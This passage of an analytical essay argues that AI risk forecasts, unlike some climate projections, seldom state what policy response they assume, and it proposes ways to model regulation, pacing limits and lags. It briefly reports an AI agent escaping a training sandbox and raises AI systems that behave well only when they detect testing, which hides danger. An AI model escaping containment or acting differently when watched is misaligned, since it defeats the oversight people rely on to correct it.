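*How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (Jones, 2025) suggests how far current spending may be from that. It starts from the covid pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of its output to fight a mortality risk of around 0.3%. The standard American value for a life is about $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than yearly US output per person. This doesn't mean that governments should spend that much, because nobody knows how far safety spending would reduce the risk.

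### Estimates that include a response

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential, at 1 in 10 over the next century. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he broke the figure into two parts. He thought there was about a 50% chance of AI more intelligent than humanity this century and, if it came, an 80% chance that people would survive and stay in charge of their future.

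Ord wrote that his estimates allow for the efforts people will probably make as the risks grow. He considered assuming "business as usual", with concern and spending staying at current levels, but thought the higher numbers would be misleading. His estimate for all existential risks together is 1 in 6, the odds of Russian roulette with one bullet. He thought the world was heading for two bullets but would remove one in time, so business as usual would mean about 1 in 3.

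Few forecasters give both numbers. The difference between Ord's two is his estimate of how much the response will help, which readers can accept or reject separately from his view of the technology. People who quote only his 1 in 10 for AI may take it as the risk without any new safety measures, which Ord thinks is higher. That would be the opposite mistake to using RCP8.5 as a forecast.

Surveys often let respondents decide what to assume about policy. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. When asked for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power, respondents gave a median answer of 5%. The median was 10% when the question specified that this would happen because people couldn't control AI. The narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one, so the wording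 evidently affects the answers a lot. Neither version told respondents what to assume about policy.

Respondents to the same survey did have to assume that scientific activity would continue "without major negative disruption" when they estimated how soon machines would outperform people at every task. A legally required pause might or might not count as such a disruption.

When a survey question doesn't specify which policy to assume, respondents who agree can appear to disagree. Suppose they all believe the risk is 20% without regulation and 5% with the regulation they expect. If half report the first number and half the second, the average is 12.5%, which none of them believes, and the two groups seem to differ by a factor of four.

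### Two probabilities that can't be compared

The figures that people quote side by side in debates about AI rest on quite different assumptions.

| Source | What it gives | What it assumes about policy |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI Researcher likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| ronbodkin | AI better than top experts in February 2029 | No pacing |
| *GATE* | Paths of investment, automation and growth | Best investment; any regulation comes from the user |
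| Jones | Run AI for 40 years, a few years or not at all | The planner stops at the best moment |
| Ord | 1 in 10 chance of existential catastrophe from AI within a century | Includes the expected response |
| Grace and colleagues | Median of 5% or 10% for extinction or severe loss of power | Each respondent decides |

A week after the AI Futures Project's update, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disagreed with it in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), putting the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under". Lifland and colleagues call it likely, which presumably means more than 50%. Their forecast assumes no slowdown, and Mowshowitz doesn't say whether his does.

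To compare them, let c be the chance if nobody slows down, s the chance of a slowdown, and r the chance that the AI arrives in 2027 despite one. The all-things-considered probability is

P = c(1 − s) + rs

Suppose c is 60% and r is 10%. If a slowdown has a 30% chance, P is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 45%. Someone who agreed completely with Lifland and colleagues about the technology would then also say "under 50%". The two forecasts would conflict only if that person thought the chance of a slowdown was below 20%.

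Mowshowitz probably disagrees about the technology. He writes "Contra the AI Futures Project" and later says that collective action to limit progress would lengthen the timelines, which suggests that his figure leaves out such action. But readers have to infer this from his phrasing. A bettor who only compared the two numbers might think they were betting on how fast AI improves, when they could be betting on whether companies will agree to slow down.

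### Regulators outside the risk model

Formal models of AI risk mostly estimate the harm that a particular system could do. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) defines risk modelling as tracing the steps from a hazard to a harm and estimating how likely and severe each path is. In one arrangement it suggests, developers build the models, independent experts audit them, and regulators compare the results with a limit on acceptable risk before allowing a system onto the market.

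The regulator in this arrangement reads the model's output but isn't part of the model. Suppose a developer estimates a 3% chance of catastrophe if a system is released, and the limit is 1%. The regulator should then refuse permission. If there is an 80% chance that the regulator refuses and the refusal holds, the system has a 20% chance of being released, and the all-things-considered risk from releasing it is 0.6%. The 3% forecast is conditional on release, and its purpose is to help the regulator prevent a release that is too risky. Touzet and colleagues leave the design of institutions and the acceptable level of risk to policymakers, so their framework doesn't supply the 80%.

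They do want developers to update risk models as new tests and incidents come in. The risk estimate then responds to observed danger, but a model that raises its estimate from 3% to 6% after an accident still doesn't predict whether the accident will lead to a law.

Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, write that current methods "cannot accommodate the number of variables and dynamic interactions" needed to describe the risks of AI. One approach they compare uses Bayesian networks, which represent causes and effects as variables joined by arrows, with a probability for each combination of values. These networks can include regulation, but their arrows can't form a loop. To represent a danger that leads to a law, which then reduces the danger, a modeller has to create separate variables for each year. Someone also has to estimate the probabilities, and Jackson and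 colleagues say well-calibrated estimates are already difficult to get from experts.

Some economic models do let AI regulation respond to danger. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman study how quickly society should adopt a technology like generative AI while people are still learning about its risks. According to Jones's summary, they find that delaying adoption can be best if the harm is partly irreversible. The regulation in their model is the optimal policy, like that of the planner who learns about tipping points in the climate model DSICE, so the model doesn't predict how legislators will react to an accident.

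*Trust AI Regulation?* (2024), by Zainab Alalawi and colleagues, comes closer to describing behaviour. In its model, users, AI developers and regulators each tend to copy strategies that have worked well for others like them. Regulators do their job properly if governments reward good work, or if users refuse to trust AI when regulation is weak. Regulation is endogenous, but it depends on rewards and trust rather than a record of dangerous incidents, and the model gives no probability of catastrophe. None of the forecasts in the table has a response function like the one Moore and colleagues built for carbon prices.

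## What AI risk modellers can take from climate modelling

Most AI forecasters lack the data to build a response function like the one Moore and colleagues built for carbon prices, but they can adopt several habits that climate modellers learned, sometimes from their own mistakes. Predicting how governments will respond is harder for AI than for climate, because AI may change faster than governments can react, and because nobody can measure its danger as well as a thermometer measures warming.

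### Writing the condition next to the number

A forecaster should state the policy assumption in the same sentence as the result, precisely enough that someone else could later check whether it held. "No regulation" is too vague. Jackson and colleagues point out that California's SB 53 already requires the largest developers to assess catastrophic risks, and that New York's RAISE Act requires them to report critical safety incidents. Companies also slow down without any law requiring it. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped a training sandbox (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Two forecasters who assume "no policy" could disagree about whether that pause counts as policy.

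Like the Medium climate scenario, an AI forecast could count laws in force and safeguards that companies demonstrably use, but not promises to slow down later. The forecaster might then write, "If companies keep their present safeguards, no government adds a law and no leading developer pauses for more than a month, the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 is 20%." (This 20% and the other risk figures below are made up.) A headline could shorten this to "20% with no new safeguards".

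The conditions a forecast assumes can also stop being true. Jackson and colleagues' workshop participants wanted modellers to record every assumption with the evidence for it, and to update a model when something important changes instead of on a fixed schedule. If a company paused AI development, a forecaster with such a record could say that day which estimates no longer applied.

### Two estimates instead of one

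People choosing a policy and people preparing for its results need different numbers, so forecasters should publish both, along with the reasoning that connects them. Applied to risk, the previous section's formula for a slowdown becomes

R = N(1 − s·e)

where N is the risk with no new policy, s is the chance of a serious response and e is the share of the risk that the response would remove. If N is 20%, s is 50% and e is 80%, then R is 12%.

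Another forecaster might put N at 12.5%, expect almost no response and also arrive at 12%. If both publish only the 12%, readers can't see that they disagree about how much response to expect. If a major safety bill then fails, the forecaster who was counting on a response should move towards 20%, while the other should barely change their estimate.

The formula assumes that a response is equally likely however dangerous AI turns out to be. Suppose AI is equally likely to be very dangerous or fairly safe. Without new policy, the risk is 36% in the first case and 4% in the second, so the average is still 20%. The overall chance of a response is also still 50% in each row below.

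| When people respond | Chance of a response if AI is very dangerous | Chance if it is fairly safe | All-things-considered risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly when the danger is real | 90% | 10% | 6.9% |
| Regardless of the danger | 50% | 50% | 12% |
| Mostly to false alarms | 10% | 90% | 17.1% |

Experts therefore need to estimate both how likely regulation is overall and how likely it is in the scenarios where it is most needed. The Resources for the Future climate projections resemble the middle row, because the model samples emissions and climate sensitivity independently.

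### Varying the response

The climate models that included a behavioural response gave very different results depending on when people began to react. The same holds for a simple AI example. Suppose the yearly risk of catastrophe rises from 1% to 5% over five years, and every response eventually cuts that risk by 80%.

| Response | Cut in risk in years 1 to 5 | Total risk over five years |
|---|---|---|
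| None | 0% throughout | 14.2% |
| Late | 0%, 0%, 0%, 0%, 80% | 10.6% |
| Steady | 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% | 6.8% |
| Early | 0%, 80%, 80%, 80%, 80% | 3.7% |

A modeller who varied only the response's final strength would miss most of this range. The set of responses tested should also include one that fades and one that backfires.

Most current AI risk models don't include a response that modellers could vary. Jackson and colleagues describe them as snapshots of a likely attack against assumed defences. Real defenders adapt, and attackers change tactics in return. Modellers could add response functions for the defenders, but they would have to estimate each new parameter, which may be correlated with all the others. Going from five parameters to ten raises the number of possible pairwise correlations from 10 to 45. Most modellers assume that the parameters are independent, which Jackson and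 colleagues think is rarely justified.

With so little data, several small models that assume different responses are probably more useful than one large model. Climate scientists also compare many models, and researchers in some fields weight each model by how well it has predicted the past. AI risk modellers have no comparable record for setting weights, but they can check whether their models rank policies in the same order. If licensing reduces risk more than incident reporting does, whether the response is early, steady or late, a government can act on that result even if the models' risk estimates differ by a factor of three.

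The AI Futures Project has begun to do something similar. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) model and compare how different ways of slowing AI would change the path of its capabilities if companies adopted them. An all-things-considered forecast would also need to include the probability that companies adopt each one.

### Hindcasting the response

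Modellers can't hindcast an AI catastrophe, because none has happened. Jackson and colleagues point out that modellers need outcomes to validate a risk model, but the model is meant to help prevent those outcomes. They suggest testing parts of the model instead. For example, in an uplift study, researchers give some novice hackers access to an AI system and measure how much more they achieve than novices without it. A modeller can then compare the measured uplift with the figure used in the model.

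The response is easier to test, because people have already responded to some incidents. A modeller could fit a response function to events up to the end of 2025 and see whether it predicts what companies and governments did in 2026. The 2026 response would look strong if the modeller counted statements, but much weaker if they counted only pauses and binding limits. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development (Fortune, 2026). On 6 September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab could responsibly keep scaling at full speed for much longer. But as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* points out, the company had released GPT-6 Astra three days earlier. Modellers should fit the function to actions, because risk depends on what people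 do.

Past data could also mislead. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index of AI capabilities grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, and that growth sped up in April 2024. A model fitted only to the earlier period would have projected about half the later growth. The hindcast of Moore and colleagues' climate model had a similar weakness, since it covered only eight fairly calm years.

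To estimate how much AI adds to cybercrime, a modeller needs to know how much there would be without AI. Jackson and colleagues expect data on attacks carried out without AI to become scarce as criminals and companies build AI into ordinary work. AI modellers will then lose their no-AI baseline, much as climate modellers can no longer observe a world without climate policy.

### Counting safety effort once

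As with the climate projections, an expert's all-things-considered estimate may already include the effect of the policy an analyst wants to evaluate. Incident records can cause the same problem. Suppose safety filters stopped 90% of misuse attempts last year and ten got through. Those ten already reflect the filters, so a modeller who applies the 90% reduction again and predicts one incident next year has counted the filters' effect twice.

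A limit on computing power creates a less obvious version of the problem. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, propose rules for deciding which work such a limit should cover. They want to let companies use the remaining computing power for safety, but they would rather classify some harmless work as capabilities research than let real capabilities research fall outside the limit.

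Suppose a company spends 80 units of computing power on capabilities and 20 on safety. A new rule limits capabilities work to 50 units, and the company moves the other 30 to safety. If 10 of those 30 units go to training that makes models both safer and more capable, a modeller should enter 30 more units of safety work but only 20 fewer units of capabilities work.

### Keeping baselines and recommendations separate from forecasts

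AI forecasters can avoid repeating the history of RCP8.5 by publishing several no-new-policy cases instead of one, for instance with slow, medium and fast technical progress, alongside at least one case in which people respond. They should also avoid calling any of these cases "the default", because readers could forget that the phrase assumes no new policy as easily as they did with "business as usual".

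When forecasters assess a recommended policy, they have to estimate both its effect if adopted and the chance that governments will adopt it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition that limits the size of AI training runs and tracks AI chips. Its authors believe this would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if governments adopted it now. If, for example, the agreement would remove 90% of a 20% risk but has a 5% chance of adoption, it lowers the expected risk only from 20% to 19.1%.

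### The missing thermometer

A response function needs a signal to respond to. Climate modellers can use global temperature, which changes slowly. Independent groups measure it, and emitters cannot alter it by changing how they report their emissions. AI has many tests, but most stop being informative after a few years. On MMLU, a 2020 test of general knowledge, GPT-3 scored 43.9%, GPT-4 scored 86.4% and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can hardly score above 93%, and Understanding AI reports that companies have stopped publishing their MMLU scores. A government that had tied its policy to these scores would now see almost no change in them.

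In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a more lasting measure. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare models by their perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ)

Here n is the number of words or word fragments in the text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th one, based on those before it. If that probability is always one in four, the perplexity is 4. Better prediction gives a lower perplexity. The logarithm of perplexity is called the loss, and developers measure it after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text.

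Eight days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed tying limits on AI to this measure. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue that society should limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Labs would agree on a series of thresholds and have to show adequate safeguards before crossing each one. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve. According to Constantin, the proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

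This would be a prescriptive response function, like Terhaar and colleagues' rule for resetting emissions. A forecaster would therefore still have to estimate whether developers will agree to it and keep to it.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. He considers loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems and write code, so it misses much of what makes them capable. Companies could also game it, and a limit on loss would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

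OpenAI's own figures support the objection about coverage. GPT-4o and OpenAI's later model o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) finds little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. A government that tracked only pretraining loss would have detected little of the rapid progress made in those years.

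The objection about gaming is also sound. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never uses the letter Z. It gives words containing Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity would be infinite and it would comply with any perplexity limit, even though it could be extremely capable. Inspectors would easily notice this trick but might miss subtler ones, so someone would have to examine the training data and methods, and perhaps retrain models briefly to reveal abilities that a company had hidden.

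Mowshowitz adds that scores are hard to compare between companies, partly because each company divides text into fragments differently. Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could solve most of this problem with a shared set of test texts. Measuring uncertainty per character instead of per fragment would also help, though a company that had trained on unusual material could still look worse than it is.

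Perplexity can still be useful. Larsen and colleagues support even a simple limit on it, because companies could agree on one soon and improve it later. Most of the alternatives also have problems. For example, a fixed limit on computing power weakens as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency doubles every year, the same limit allows the equivalent of eight times as much training after three years.

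Even a perfect measure of capability would not measure danger. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of perplexity. Climate economists have a milder version of this problem, since they agree on what 3 °C of warming means but dispute how much damage it does. AI modellers also lack an agreed equivalent of temperature, so a model that relies on one signal is fragile. It would be safer to run the same response function separately on perplexity, capability scores and incident records, and to report how far the results differ.

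### When danger grows faster than the response

In the first section's worked example, policy reacts to the current temperature. Suppose that it reacts instead to the temperature of 20 years earlier, because people take time to notice, argue and pass laws:

m(t) = g[T(t − 20) − 1.4]

Nobody cuts emissions for the first 20 years, and the world warms by 0.36 °C in that time. With a response of middle strength (g = 1), warming after 75 years is 2.30 °C, compared with 2.14 °C without the lag. Even with the lag, policy prevents almost half a degree of the warming that would occur without it.

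Danger from AI might grow ten times faster than the climate warms. At that speed, the 1.35 °C of warming expected over 75 years without policy would take 7.5 years. With the same 20-year lag, all of it would happen before any response began.

| Lag before policy reacts | Original speed, after 75 years | Ten times faster, after 7.5 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.14 °C | 2.14 °C |
| 1 year | 2.15 °C | 2.21 °C |
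| 2 years | 2.15 °C | 2.30 °C |
| 5 years | 2.17 °C | 2.65 °C |
| 20 years | 2.30 °C | 2.75 °C |

Cutting the lag from five years to one hardly matters at the original speed, but prevents 0.44 °C of warming at ten times that speed. The harm a lag does depends on how much the danger grows during it, so a two-year lag in the fast case does as much harm as a 20-year lag in the slow one.

The lag for AI is unknown, and the factor of ten is only an illustration. The history of climate institutions suggests that the lag could be long. Scientists met in Villach, Austria, in 1980 and 1985 to discuss human influence on the climate, and governments created the IPCC in 1988. OECD's *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks* recounts that only in 1995 did an IPCC report state that the evidence suggested a discernible human influence. Reaching that shared finding alone took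 15 years from the first Villach meeting, twice the length of the fast scenario.

Some people have concluded from climate change that AI needs a quicker process. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said before the first AI safety summit that the world had taken too long to coordinate on climate change and could not risk the same delay with AI, according to DailyAI's *DeepMind’s CEO draws comparison between AI risks and the climate crisis* (2023). Noema published a proposal for a global AI observatory that would resemble the IPCC but work far faster. Carnegie Endowment (2024) suggested United Nations reports on a cycle of several years, with governments deeply involved so that they would accept the conclusions. That pace would suit slow questions, but one cycle could take up most of the time available in the table above. A United Nations scientific panel on AI released a preliminary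 report on 1 July 2026, according to the OECD.

Such a body would face difficulties besides speed. IAPS's *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI’s Risks* argues that AI's effects are harder to measure and predict than those of climate change, and more entangled in rivalry between states. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop liked the idea of an institution that compares independent models, as the IPCC does, but warned that the IPCC's need for consensus had exposed it to pressure from governments that preferred low estimates. AI companies would have similar reasons to prefer low estimates of the risks from their own products.

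### Hidden and irreversible harm

Unlike warming, the danger from an AI system might be hidden, if the system behaves well only when it can tell that someone is testing it. People would then respond to the danger they can see, which may be a small part of the total. In the worked example, if people see only half of the warming, a response of strength 1 acts like one of strength 0.5, and final warming is 2.38 °C instead of 2.14 °C. With AI, the visible share could shrink as systems improve, so the response might weaken as the danger grew.

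Most climate models in which policy responds also assume that people can learn from harm. A heatwave kills some people and alarms many more, who then have decades to act. Human extinction or a permanent loss of control over AI would leave nobody able to correct the mistake, so only smaller accidents, tests or arguments can trigger a response.

If policy responds to warnings, the risk depends on whether a warning comes before the catastrophe. Suppose that each year there is a 2% chance of a catastrophe and a 10% chance of an accident alarming enough to cause a fully effective response. The catastrophe comes first about one time in six. If the chance of such an accident is also 2%, the catastrophe comes first half the time. A forecaster who uses a response function for AI should therefore estimate how often serious warnings occur and how often people ignore them. Forecasters can't get these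 numbers from climate data, because warming produces warnings almost continuously.

### Responses that add to risk

A measure meant to reduce danger can increase it. Kaplan worries that a limit on pretraining would lead companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. Companies could also keep looking for better training methods during the limit and apply them all at once when it ends. Larsen and colleagues call this stored-up progress an overhang. Someone might also leak or steal the new methods, which would help other developers catch up.

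For example, suppose AI capability normally rises by 10 points a year. Under a two-year limit it stays level, but researchers still discover improvements worth 6 points a year. When the limit ends, companies apply those improvements, and capability rises by 12 points within a few weeks. It is still 8 points below the original trend, but the people testing these systems face more than a year's worth of change in those weeks.

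Whether the limit was worthwhile depends on how people used the two years. Larsen and colleagues argue that an overhang does net harm only if the faster progress afterwards outweighs the time gained, and that lifting the limit gradually would reduce the jump. They would also prefer to restrict the search for better training methods. A modeller can represent these effects by letting a response change the speed of later progress, instead of subtracting a fixed amount of risk.

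### A small number of companies

Climate policy depends on nearly 200 governments and billions of people who drive, farm and heat their homes. Only a few companies build the most capable AI systems, so AI policy could respond much faster. OpenAI's September pause needed no election, treaty or change in public opinion. If three or four companies stopped at once, the whole field could change direction within days.

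Competition, however, gives a company less reason to pause if it expects its rivals to carry on. OpenAI says its pause came "at a real competitive cost". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes AI executives and researchers who increasingly doubt they can safely slow the race on their own and want governments or rivals to impose restraint on everyone.

A smooth response function describes the average of many separate decisions, so it is a poor fit for AI policy, which may depend on a few decisions that affect one another. Suppose each of four companies would pause only if it expected the other three to do so. All four might carry on for years despite growing alarm, then stop together after one credible agreement. A modeller would do better to represent each company's decision separately and estimate the chance of an agreement directly. The modeller would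 learn less from surveys of public opinion, which were central to calibrating Moore and colleagues' model, than from the companies' contracts, finances and beliefs about one another.

### Complacency and fatalism

Including a response in a forecast may make readers complacent. If they hear that the risk is 12% because governments will probably act, they may leave the matter to governments. That would make the response less likely and the forecast too low. The *Wall Street Journal* op-ed that relied on Hausfather's article to dismiss rapid emissions cuts suggests that this concern is reasonable.

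Leaving out the policy response can also lead people to give up, because someone who sees only a high no-policy risk estimate may think that disaster is coming whatever anyone does. Second Thoughts' *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* warns that panic is a poor strategy and recommends a long-term effort to build organisations that can develop good policies and earn the trust of people in power.

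That advice conflicts with Hassabis's call for immediate action if the dangerous period is only a year or two away. *Notes from the other existential risk*, by someone who has spent a career on climate change, finds the debates about AI safety strikingly familiar but cautions that people working on AI may have less time to learn. Patient preparation can still make a later response faster. If officials already know whom to call, have a draft law and can inspect a data centre, the lag might be one year instead of five. Wiener and Rowell (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence and Existential Risk*, also look to climate policy for lessons about AI.

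Publishing both the no-policy figure and the all-things-considered figure addresses both worries better than publishing either alone. From "20% if nobody does more, 12% with the effort we expect", readers can see that the effort matters and that some risk remains even if it succeeds. The pair could still mislead people who remember only the smaller number. Forecasters could test this by randomly assigning readers to see one figure, the other or both, then asking how large they think the risk is and whether they would support a new safety law.
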